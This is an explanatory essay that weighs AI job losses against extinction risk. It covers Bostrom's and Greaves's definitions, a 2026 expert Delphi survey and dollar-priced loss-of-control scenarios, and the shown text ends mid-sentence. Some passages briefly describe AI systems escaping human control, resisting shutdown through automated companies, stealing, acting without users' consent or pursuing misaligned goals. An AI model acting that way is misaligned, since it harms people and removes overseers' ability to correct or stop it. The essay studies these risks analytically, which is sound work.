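# Weighing the existential and non-existential risks of AGI and superintelligence together

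## The two kinds of risk and what a common scale requires

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harms of very different sizes. If AI systems can do office work more cheaply than people, tens of millions of clerks, bookkeepers and programmers could permanently lose their occupations. Some researchers fear that far more capable systems could cause human extinction. Almost everyone would agree that extinction is worse, but it is much harder to say how much worse, or which harm deserves more effort to prevent if job loss is likely and extinction is not.

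Weighing the two kinds of risk together requires a common scale, a single measure that applies to both. Building one requires defining the harms so that they do not overlap, assigning a probability to each, and finding a unit for their size. None of these steps is easy, and much of the disagreement starts with the definitions.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at least as well as people on most or all intellectual tasks. Definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the benchmark and divides cognition into ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI; GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, which would make people a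 poor benchmark for generality. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. Definitions of ASI also vary, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system more capable than large organisations of people.

Lost jobs can't be neatly assigned to AGI and extinction to ASI. Genewein and colleagues expect falling costs to turn the mental work that today's systems can do into a commodity, even if the best systems stop improving. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that systems well short of superhuman ability in every field can become hard to control once people deploy them widely or connect them to consequential decisions.

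Comparing the two kinds of risk became pressing in 2026 because both began to look near at the same time. In one paper, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind judged some industrialisation of mental work highly plausible and did not rule out that AI progress might keep accelerating. In September, staff of AI laboratories publicly warned of extinction while the dispute over AI and jobs continued. Officials and funders who listened to both concerns had no agreed way to weigh them against each other.

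### Where the line between the kinds runs

The most cited definition of existential risk is probably that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*. He describes the magnitude of a risk by its scope (how many people it endangers), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity alone give a grid of six cells, with his examples in them:

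| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". All other risks are non-existential. They range from a lost job to millions of deaths, and humanity as a whole could recover from any of them.

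The word "catastrophic" can describe both existential and non-existential risks, because it means only that the harm is very large. The threshold varies by source. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, uses the word when a harm reaches about a tenth of the world's population and recovery remains possible, and gives mass unemployment from automation as an example. Other writers also call extinction a catastrophe.

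Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world where civilisation survives in a terrible form. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, quotes Ord's definition as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and treats it as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's longer one, since extinction also destroys potential.

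All these definitions separate existential from non-existential risks by whether humanity can recover, so the death toll alone may not settle which kind a disaster is. If a disaster kills a billion people and the remaining seven billion or so keep or rebuild a working civilisation, it was non-existential. Bostrom's examples of endurable risks include a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years. Now suppose that a regime takes over the whole world without bloodshed, uses AI to hold on to power, and keeps most people in misery for as long as there are people. That is an existential catastrophe, even though nobody died in the takeover. When Bostrom redrew the grid with finer divisions in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he put an "ephemeral global tyranny" outside the existential corner because such a tyranny ends.

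The office jobs are a harder case because their loss is also permanent. But Bostrom counts a harm as endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and Sienicki and Sienicki add that a civilisation can recover without recreating today's institutions. A world that has found other work or other incomes for its former clerks has recovered in this sense, even if the old jobs never return. A permanent loss can therefore be non-existential, as long as it leaves most of humanity's future open.

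Calamity Theory's *Endgame Philosophy* argues that the grid sets the bar for its top class needlessly high and puts violence on a planetary scale in a lesser class. Bostrom had already answered part of this objection, writing that calling a risk endurable does not mean calling it acceptable, and that what humanity can endure may be terminal for a persecuted people. This answers the charge of indifference, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about priority, since if one class of harms always comes first, every other class has to wait. IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* makes a more technical objection to a later version of the grid, in which personal, local and global scope describe how far a harm reaches in space, whereas "transgenerational" describes how long it lasts. Anyone turning the grid into a measure would want to keep reach and duration separate.

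There is a further difficulty with permanence, which is that nobody living through a disaster can be sure of it. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. Strictly speaking, humanity's potential survives, because a good future remains possible, but it would be odd to deny that something existential had happened. She therefore prefers to define the notion by expected value, that is, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Leaving out her refinements about how to compute the probabilities, an event C is an existential catastrophe when

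loss(C) > α × loss(immediate extinction),

where each loss is a fall in the expected value of humanity's future and α is some large fraction. She would accept 90%, and finds 50% reasonable too.

Bostrom's grid puts the two kinds of harm in different categories, but under Greaves's definition they differ in amount, so they already share a common scale and somebody has to choose where to draw the line. Whether humanity can recover then no longer settles by itself whether a catastrophe is existential. Greaves describes a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people in this century, after which life returns to normal. The loss could be as great as that from extinction even though humanity recovers, and she suggests adding a condition of permanence for anyone who wants to exclude such cases.

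### Expected loss, and the difference between order and amount

The usual way to account for probability is to calculate an expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In an invented example, there is a 50% chance that 100 million office workers lose their occupations for good, and a one in 10,000 chance that all eight billion people die. The expected losses are 50 million jobs and 800,000 lives. Comparing them requires stating how many lost jobs are as bad as one death. At 20 jobs to a death, the extinction risk is equivalent to 16 million lost jobs, so unemployment is the graver risk. At 200, it is equivalent to 160 million, so extinction is graver. The two risks are equal at 62.5 jobs to a death. If the chance of extinction is instead one in 1,000, they are equal at 6.25, and few people would value a life at less than that.

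The example counts only the eight billion deaths that extinction would cause. Bostrom also counts the generations who would never live when he argues for giving extinction priority, and including them would make the other figures tiny by comparison.

The probabilities deserve as much suspicion as the exchange rate. In 2013 Bostrom granted that estimates of total existential risk lean heavily on subjective judgment, and Sienicki and Sienicki decline to offer a number at all. What they do offer is a way of keeping the accounts straight:

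P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without that catastrophe).

Here the catastrophe is a specified civilisation-scale disaster, and Q is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome once it has struck. If the chance of catastrophe is 2% and Q is 95%, the first term is 0.1%. The second term covers existential outcomes that occur without such a disaster, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence. The formula only organises the estimates, but it can help prevent double counting. Someone who enters "catastrophe, 2%" and "extinction" as separate items and adds up the expected deaths has counted some of the same disasters twice.

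Calculating expected loss also requires a cardinal scale, which measures how much worse one harm is than another. An ordinal scale gives only their order. Suppose experts rate harms from 1 to 5, as a Delphi study of AI risks did in 2026. Multiplying ratings by probabilities gives 0.5 for a 10% chance of a level-5 harm and 1 for a certain level-1 harm, so the certain minor harm seems worse. But if the ratings give only the order, the top level could equally be labeled 1,000. The levels would stay in the same order, but the 10% chance would now score 100 and seem far worse than the certain minor harm. With ordinal ratings, the result therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

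Bostrom's grid gives only a partial, ordinal ranking of risks. If two risks are equally probable, the one with greater scope and severity is more serious, but Bostrom notes that how much more serious may not be obvious. The grid also does not rank a genocide against the thinning of the ozone layer, because the genocide is worse in intensity and the thinning is worse in scope.

Sienicki and Sienicki doubt that a cardinal scale could cover even the existential risks alone. They describe the state of humanity by biological survival, civilisational capacity and meaningful human agency, and see no need for these to share a scale. For example, a large and healthy population might be permanently powerless, while the survivors of enormous mortality might rebuild. Someone who follows Greaves can coherently reply that value is the shared unit, but this moves the dispute into ethics, where research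 on AI cannot settle it. Greaves acknowledges that it is controversial whether premature extinction would be enormously bad. A view on which outcomes are worse only if they are worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway may rate extinction as much less bad than a view that adds up all future welfare.

### One list, one unit, one budget

People who argue about weighing these risks together are often arguing about different questions: whether lost jobs and extinction belong on the same list, whether a single unit can measure both, or whether efforts to reduce them should draw on the same budget. A person can answer yes to any one of these and no to the others.

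A shared list may help readers notice that one cause, such as hasty deployment, contributes to several harms, and it requires no view about their relative size. Measuring those harms in a shared unit, however, requires the exchange rate and the ethical assumptions just described.

Measuring both kinds of risk in a common unit would not settle how to divide a budget between them, because the division also depends on how much spending can reduce each risk. Bostrom remarked in 2002 that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if our actions can make a significant difference to its probability. If retraining schemes would prevent a tenth of the lost jobs, and nobody can name a project that would lower the chance of extinction, then the next dollar should go to retraining, even for a donor who thinks extinction incomparably worse. If a cheap safety measure is available but unused, the dollar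 should go to that instead. Budgets can also be divided without a common unit, as parliaments do every year when they bargain and vote over funding for hospitals, schools and armies.

One of four recurring answers to the general problem is that existential risk comes first. Bostrom's rule of thumb for impersonal altruism, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He does not claim that the rule always holds.

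Others hold that demonstrated harms come first, because their victims are real. They can cite the over 1,000 cases that Grey and Segerie count in the AI Incident Database, in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. They can also point out that many extinction scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. The standard reply, which Grey and Segerie also report, is that humanity cannot learn from an existential mistake.

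A more economic approach converts everything into one unit, such as dollars or years of healthy life, and compares expected losses. Its users must state their assumptions about the value of a life and the chance of disaster, so critics can change a number and see whether the conclusion still holds.

The remaining answer is to assess the two kinds of risk separately, each by its own methods. Sienicki and Sienicki analyse extinction on its own because evidence that AI can do severe harm is not yet evidence that it can kill everyone or make recovery impossible, and this is perhaps the best reason for separate assessment. But somebody must still divide the money between the two afterwards, and that division will imply a rate of exchange between the harms, even if it is never written down.

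## The 2026 Delphi study: 24 AI risks on five severity levels

One way to compare lost jobs with lost lives is to have experts place both on the same scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asking 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do between 2025 and 2030. The core researchers, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran the survey in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. How alarming this is depends on the definition of catastrophic, which on this scale includes a loss of $100 billion.

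The 24 risks come from the AI Risk Repository, a database in which Peter Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 categories. These include discrimination, fraud, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users. Extinction appears only at the top of the severity scale, as a possible result of any risk on the list, and is not a category itself. The experts judged how severe the results of each risk might be, so they never compared unemployment with extinction directly. That comparison follows from how the researchers defined severity.

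### Three rounds of estimates

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answer. After each round, the organisers show everyone the group's estimates and the reasons behind them, and each expert may revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Repeating the questions helps to remove disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently, so those that remain are more likely to be real.

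The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. In the later rounds, experts saw charts of the group's ratings, other experts' comments and summaries of those comments. One expert revised the scores for competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems) after concluding from the comments that such a race could lead to quite severe harms. The survey form carried over everyone's earlier answers, which saved time but may also have encouraged people to leave them unchanged.

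For each risk, each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who thought AI fraud might do either minor or catastrophic harm could put points on both levels. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices and add no AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would sway the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

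Participants rated only the risks they knew about. Thirty-four claimed expertise in environmental harm, 66 in inequality and unemployment, 120 in dangerous capabilities and 163 in lack of transparency. A different group therefore rated each risk, and the researchers warn that people may be particularly worried about their own field. If specialists in employment are calmer about AI than specialists in biological weapons, that may partly explain why the two risks received different ratings.

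The panel for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* included risk managers from financial firms and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes. But 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America, and some participants had nominated themselves, which probably favoured people who were already concerned about AI risks.

### The severity table

The experts worked from a table that defines each level for ten kinds of harm. Four of them are enough to show how it works:

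| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | at most minor injuries | under $10,000 | at most limited restrictions | at most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | significant restrictions on thousands of people | election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
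| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | major violations affecting thousands | systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | near-total suppression of rights for up to millions | authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | complete abolition of rights, or a global human rights catastrophe | global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

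The other six columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, discrimination and privacy. MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. An outcome therefore counts as catastrophic if it reaches the fifth level in any one column, even if it is negligible in the other nine.

Under this rule, two experts can give the same answer for different reasons. One participant rated power centralisation "severe" because they imagined large AI companies squeezing out start-ups and wiping out $100 million to $10 billion of investors' equity. Another could give the same rating because they expected AI to help an authoritarian government take over a country. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss.

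The money column also has a gap, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. The top level began at $10 billion in the first draft, but the researchers raised the threshold after pilot tests, partly because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They decided against an extra level to fill the gap because they thought it would make the survey more tiring without making it much more precise.

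The severity table has no column for some harms, including harm to AI systems. The panel rated risks to AI welfare, but the researchers left those ratings out of their main charts because participants had struggled to rate harm to an AI using a table that describes harm to people.

### What the experts concluded

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

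| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

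Dangerous capabilities are abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-copying, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Power centralisation is partly an economic risk, because its definition includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

Inequality and unemployment did not make the top five, but they moved up the ranking when the experts assumed some mitigation. Only five risks then had a chance of catastrophe above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while power centralisation was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment. Misalignment fell to 9%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that once people have taken sensible precautions, inequality and unemployment are more likely to cause a catastrophe than AI systems that pursue their own goals. One participant said the economic risk persists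 because inequality is deeply entrenched in economic and social systems, which safeguards on AI would leave largely unchanged.

Mitigation lowered the mean severity of every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The largest falls in the chance of catastrophe were ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and eight for misalignment. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading these falls as proof that the risks are easy to reduce. A risk that starts at 21% has further to fall than one that starts at 10%.

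The confidence intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average, so they do not show how far individuals disagreed. The researchers report that opinions diverged most over the probability of catastrophe, and that risks without a historical record, such as misalignment, were especially hard to estimate. One participant gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, while the panel's average was about 14%. When all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that question, although it ranked 20th by severity.

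The absolute numbers are open to doubt because the participants were specialists in AI risk without a track record as forecasters, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those tournaments defined catastrophe far more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths, so the definition must explain some of the gap, but nobody can tell how much.

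Combining the 18 risks into one overall probability would also be a mistake, because they are far from independent. A biological weapon designed with AI belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", and a race between developers could make it more likely. A calculation that ignored these links and gave each risk a 10% chance of catastrophe would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%.

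MIT's Sloan School of Management summarised the catastrophic risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". This follows the researchers' argument that many frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The guidelines they cite come from dam safety, where the main fear is that a failure will kill people downstream. The argument therefore works well for a risk whose catastrophes would kill a million people but is much weaker for one whose catastrophes would cost $100 billion and kill nobody, and the averages do not separate these cases.

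### Averaging the levels

The mean severities come from a weighted average. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart on the project's website, has a worked example. A risk has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor harm, 30% of substantial harm, 15% of severe harm and 5% of catastrophic harm. With the levels numbered from 1 to 5, its expected severity is

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55.

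The same result comes from starting at 1 and adding the chance of reaching each higher level:

1 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 2.55.

Here 0.80 is the chance of at least minor harm, 0.50 the chance of at least substantial harm, and so on. This second version makes the assumption easy to see. Moving one percentage point of probability from negligible to minor harm raises the score exactly as much as moving one from severe to catastrophic harm. In the money column, the first change could mean a loss of $11,000 instead of $9,000, while the second means a loss of at least $100 billion instead of at most $10 billion.

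Replacing the level numbers with dollars shows how much this matters. If every outcome causes the smallest financial loss its level allows, with zero for the lowest level, the expected loss in the example is about $5 billion. The 5% chance of catastrophe accounts for 99.7% of that loss but only 0.25 of the 2.55 score, or about a tenth.

Another invented risk has a 45% chance of minor harm and a 55% chance of substantial harm. It also scores 2.55, but its expected loss on the same basis is about $550,000, about 9,000 times smaller than the previous risk's. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm would score 3 and rank above both, even though it could cost at most $100 million.

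Each step in the money column multiplies the loss by a hundred or more, so the levels can be read as a logarithmic scale, like earthquake magnitudes. This gives the equal steps a meaning, but averaging the levels then amounts to averaging the logarithms of the losses. Expected loss averages the losses themselves, and so gives more weight to the rare, enormous losses that concern people who worry about extinction.

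Under business as usual, misalignment had about a 17% chance of causing catastrophe (the 9% that remained after mitigation plus the eight percentage points that mitigation removed), compared with 12.8% for false information. Yet false information made the top five by mean severity and misalignment did not, so the experts must have put more of the remaining probability for false information on the higher of the other four levels. Someone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes should rank the risks by their chance of catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues also report, rather than by the mean.

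### From $100 billion to extinction

Ranking by the chance of catastrophe avoids using an average, but it still treats all outcomes in the top level, level 5, as equal. Participants described three outcomes that all fall in that level. One pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lose their jobs for a year, the $100 billion loss counts as catastrophic, and that this could happen while society as a whole prospers. Another wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently dividing $100 billion by the five years of the survey. A third imagined an AI system with laboratory access accidentally creating a virus that kills everyone.

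The comment about engineers also raises the question of whether to subtract gains from losses. If companies save as much as their former employees lose, an economist might say that the total loss is close to zero and the real problem is who gains and who loses. The definitions don't specify whether to subtract gains, or whether to compare harms with those in a world without AI. Another expert complained about the missing comparison when rating biased AI systems, since the human decisions that such systems replace may be biased too.

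The table also implies a price for a death, because it treats a given number of deaths and a given sum of money as equally severe. The prices below follow arithmetically from its thresholds, but the researchers neither calculated nor endorsed them.

| Point on the scale | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied price of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of "substantial" | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
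| Bottom of "severe" | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Top of "severe" | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Bottom of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The price per death starts at $1 million, falls to $10,000 within the "severe" level, and then rises to $100,000 at the bottom of the top level because of the gap in the money column. There is no ethical reason for this pattern. One of the software engineers also earns $100,000 a year, so on this scale a million engineers out of work for a year are as bad as a million deaths. Hardly anyone would accept that rate if it were stated explicitly.

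The rate can become absurd within the top level. Level 5 includes both a loss of $100 billion and the deaths of all eight billion people, and treating these as equal values each death at $12.50.

Rich countries commonly set the value of a statistical life (the sum a society will pay to prevent one expected death) at several million dollars. At $10 million per life, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which the table classes as severe. Financial harms therefore reach the top level much sooner than deadly ones, and this may have raised the economic risks in the ranking. Saeri and colleagues also compare their results with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that errs in the opposite direction. It pairs 1,000 deaths caused by AI with a $200 billion loss, which implies $200 million per death, 2,000 times the value at the catastrophic threshold in their own table.

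The experts' figures of 11% for unemployment and 9% for misalignment don't show which risk is graver, because the experts did not estimate what fraction of misalignment catastrophes would lead to extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that an unemployment catastrophe costs $1 trillion and that one in 100 misalignment catastrophes kills everyone. The expected loss from unemployment is then $110 billion. The expected number of deaths from extinction through misalignment is 9% × 1% × 8 billion, or 7.2 million, which comes to $7.2 trillion even at only $1 million per life. If just one in 100,000 misalignment catastrophes leads to extinction, the figure falls to 7,200 deaths, or $7.2 billion, and unemployment may well be the graver risk.

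The researchers recognise much of the problem. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in, which shares the top level with a million deaths, might belong with more than 100 million deaths. They propose a separate Delphi study in which experts would first agree on which harms are equally severe. This would make the comparisons between different kinds of harm explicit, but AI experts have no special authority to decide how many deaths are as bad as a dictatorship.

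### Are coarse levels still useful?

Many organisations rank hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that such a grid can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and that it can do worse than chance when more severe hazards are less likely.

Suppose a matrix takes its severity levels from the money column and has two bands of likelihood, divided at 50%. A 60% chance of losing $110 million is "likely" and "severe", and a 40% chance of losing $9 billion is "unlikely" and "severe". The matrix ranks the first risk higher, although its expected loss is $66 million and the second's is $3.6 billion. AI risks often have the pattern that worried Cox, since some job losses are very likely and extinction is much less likely.

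The Delphi study avoids half of this problem because the experts gave probabilities as percentages instead of choosing a band. But the chart with the worked example is still something like a matrix, with expected severity on one axis and the chance of at least substantial harm on the other. MIT FutureTech describes risks in the upper right as needing immediate attention. The axes are not independent, because the chance of at least substantial harm is one of the terms in expected severity (the 0.50 in the sum above). A risk that often causes moderate harm scores high on both axes, while one with a small chance of extinction and otherwise negligible effects scores low on both.

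The best defence of coarse scales is that precise ones would be misleading when nobody has good data. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, and would accept "a mediocre answer to the right question" over an excellent answer to the wrong one. In probabilistic risk assessment, a method from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. Nuclear engineers can often draw on records of component failures. Advanced AI has little comparable history and may fail in new ways, so the paper recommends broad bands of likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude.

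Their framework sorts outcomes into six Harm Severity Levels, which count displaced jobs. The Delphi table has no column for work, so it counts a lost job mainly as lost income. Counting jobs directly is useful because a clerk who never works again loses more than a salary. But it still requires deciding how many lost jobs are as bad as one death, and adding a sixth level doesn't make that decision easier.

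The methods of assessment also differ. An assessor using the framework starts with a particular AI system and traces a path from one of its abilities to a harm, for instance from reasoning skill to the exploitation of a software vulnerability to a critical infrastructure failure. The assessor records the evidence and assumptions for each step, so a critic can dispute one step without rejecting the whole estimate. A Delphi participant who gives "weapons and cyberattacks" a 20% chance of catastrophe may have had any number of paths in mind. The written comments reveal some of these paths, but the average combines estimates based on all of them.

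Coarse levels are adequate for quickly deciding which risks deserve a closer look, as long as the risks differ by more than the width of a level. If one risk would probably cost thousands of dollars and another billions, mistakes about the exact sums hardly matter. But the mean severities of the top five risks lie within 0.05 points of each other, and a single level can span a factor of 100, so the scale is far too coarse to distinguish them. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how much any safeguard would achieve or cost, which a budget depends on too.

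Wisakanto and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI companies' responsible scaling policies, which set out the safety measures a developer will take as its systems become more capable. They argue that the categories in these policies are so coarse that it is difficult to capture how severe a risk is. The top level of the Delphi table has the same problem, which could be partly fixed by adding a level that began at, say, a billion deaths. This would have shown how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities the experts meant for disasters on that scale, and they would have had to fill in only one more box for each risk and scenario.

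## Loss of control scenarios priced in dollars

A scale in dollars has no upper limit, so in principle it can show how much worse extinction would be than a severe recession. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used such a scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They searched 130 works for loss of control scenarios, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. They found 40 scenarios, but only 12 described the outcome in enough detail to estimate its cost.

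Each estimate is what a scenario would cost if it happened. The researchers did not say how likely any scenario is, so these estimates are not expected losses.

### Strict and bounded loss of control

Strict loss of control covers events that are permanent and as severe as possible, notably human extinction. Bounded loss of control covers events that do great damage but people can eventually contain, perhaps at enormous cost. Smaller failures, such as an AI agent buying something without asking its user, are called "deviation". Stix and colleagues set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion in damage. This is the $1 billion threshold, adjusted for inflation, that American security agencies used in 2011 to decide when a cyberattack on data was a national-level event.

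| Outcome | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | average of a value for lives and total world wealth |
| Pandemic that kills 25 to 35% of people | $120 trillion | $50,000 per death |
| Decades of economic dislocation | $16.7 trillion | the Great Depression |
| Pandemic that throws the world into chaos | $14.4 trillion | COVID-19 |
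| Paralysis of American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country |
| Conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | forecasts for a conflict over Taiwan |
| Blackouts in the US and the EU | $2.26 trillion | value of the missing electricity |
| Anxiety spread by an AI email tool | $6.32 billion a year | medical bills |
| Theft by an AI system | $3 billion | the "billions" in the original story |

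The taxonomy classifies scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Stix and colleagues use economic cost as a proxy for both and enter the same dollar figure on both axes of their chart, so every scenario lies on the diagonal. This leaves no place for a harm that is permanent but has a low economic cost. For example, a permanent world dictatorship established without bloodshed might cost less than a hurricane if it kept factories running. The researchers exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain to price. One of their sources, the philosopher Leonard Dung, describes permanent disempowerment, but they enter his scenario as extinction, the form he considers most likely.

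### Two estimates, step by step

Stix and colleagues price each of the four extinction scenarios at $543.5 trillion, the average of two figures. The first is $600 trillion, taken from *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) by Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar. The second is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, which they reason would lose all its value if nobody were left.

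The estimate for economic dislocation starts from a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. In it, people struggle to shut down a network of automated companies, and even the best case brings "decades of economic dislocation, deprivation, and possibly famine". Stix and colleagues compare this to the Great Depression, when world output fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1932. The same fall from 2025's world output of $111.3 trillion would be a loss of $16.7 trillion.

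By these figures, extinction is as bad as 33 depressions, or 36 if Posner's figure is used alone. The chart makes the gap look even smaller because it converts dollars to a logarithmic score from 0 to 100. Extinction scores almost exactly 100 and the depression about 90.

The cost estimate for the depression is probably far too low. It covers only a single year at the bottom, when output had fallen 15% by the third year. If output was down 5% in the first year and 10% in the second, the three years together would cost twice as much. The scenario also lasts for decades and may include famine, yet its estimated cost is only 16% above that of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. Stix and colleagues call the estimate extremely conservative, but underestimating the depression's cost makes extinction look worse by comparison, so the true ratio on this method would be even lower than 33.

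### Where Posner's $600 trillion comes from

Posner's book argues that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes such as asteroid strikes. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a long review of the book, reconstructs the figure for extinction:

6 billion deaths × 2 × $50,000 = $600 trillion.

The 2 accounts for future generations. Posner doubled the number of deaths, so everyone who might ever be born, taken together, counts as much as the population of 2004. A strict person-affecting view would give them no weight, but doubling is still a tiny allowance if humanity has a long future. About 100 billion people have lived so far, and another 100 billion at the same price per life would add $5,000 trillion.

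The $50,000 is stranger. Posner accepted the usual evidence that a life in a rich country is worth a few million dollars, but proposed dividing the value by 100 when the probability of death is below one in a million. He gave three reasons, and Parson finds none of them persuasive:

- Studies of how people trade money against danger do not cover such small risks. Parson replies that they hardly could, since at $5 million per life a one-in-a-million risk is worth only $5, and that missing evidence is no reason to choose a lower value.
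- People tend to ignore tiny risks. But they often overestimate them when the danger is unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreadful, as extinction surely is.
- The price people put on each unit of risk changes when risks are large, so perhaps it also changes when they are very small. In the standard theory, however, the price settles at a constant value once the risk falls below roughly one in 1,000.

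The discount also produces an absurd ranking, with some smaller disasters priced above extinction. Posner considered an asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people. Its annual probability, about one in 250,000, is above his cut-off, so he valued each life at $2 million and the whole disaster at $3 quadrillion, five times his price for the death of everyone. In a 2005 talk, according to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, he priced a plague that would kill 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion.

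Posner divided what governments spend on preventing a disaster by the loss it would cause, to get the annual probability at which that spending would make sense. If scientists think the disaster is much more likely than that, governments should probably spend more. An artificially low estimate of the loss is safe for this purpose, because a higher one would only strengthen the case for spending. But comparing the same estimate with the cost of a depression makes extinction look less important than it is.

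The discount may not apply to AI. If the annual chance of extinction through AI is above one in a million, as most people who worry about it believe, Posner's rule requires the full $2 million per life. Extinction then costs $24 quadrillion, about 1,400 times the cost of a depression. Stix and colleagues instead use $50,000 as the general value of a statistical life and apply it to their deadlier pandemic as well, which at least makes the pandemic cost less than extinction. But they did not update Posner's population figure. With 8 billion people, his formula gives $800 trillion at $50,000 per life.

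Divided among the people now alive, Posner's $600 trillion comes to $75,000 each. The US Environmental Protection Agency's value for a life was about $6.1 million when Sunstein, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, discussed it, and about $10 million is now common. The choice of value matters enormously, even when future generations count for nothing:

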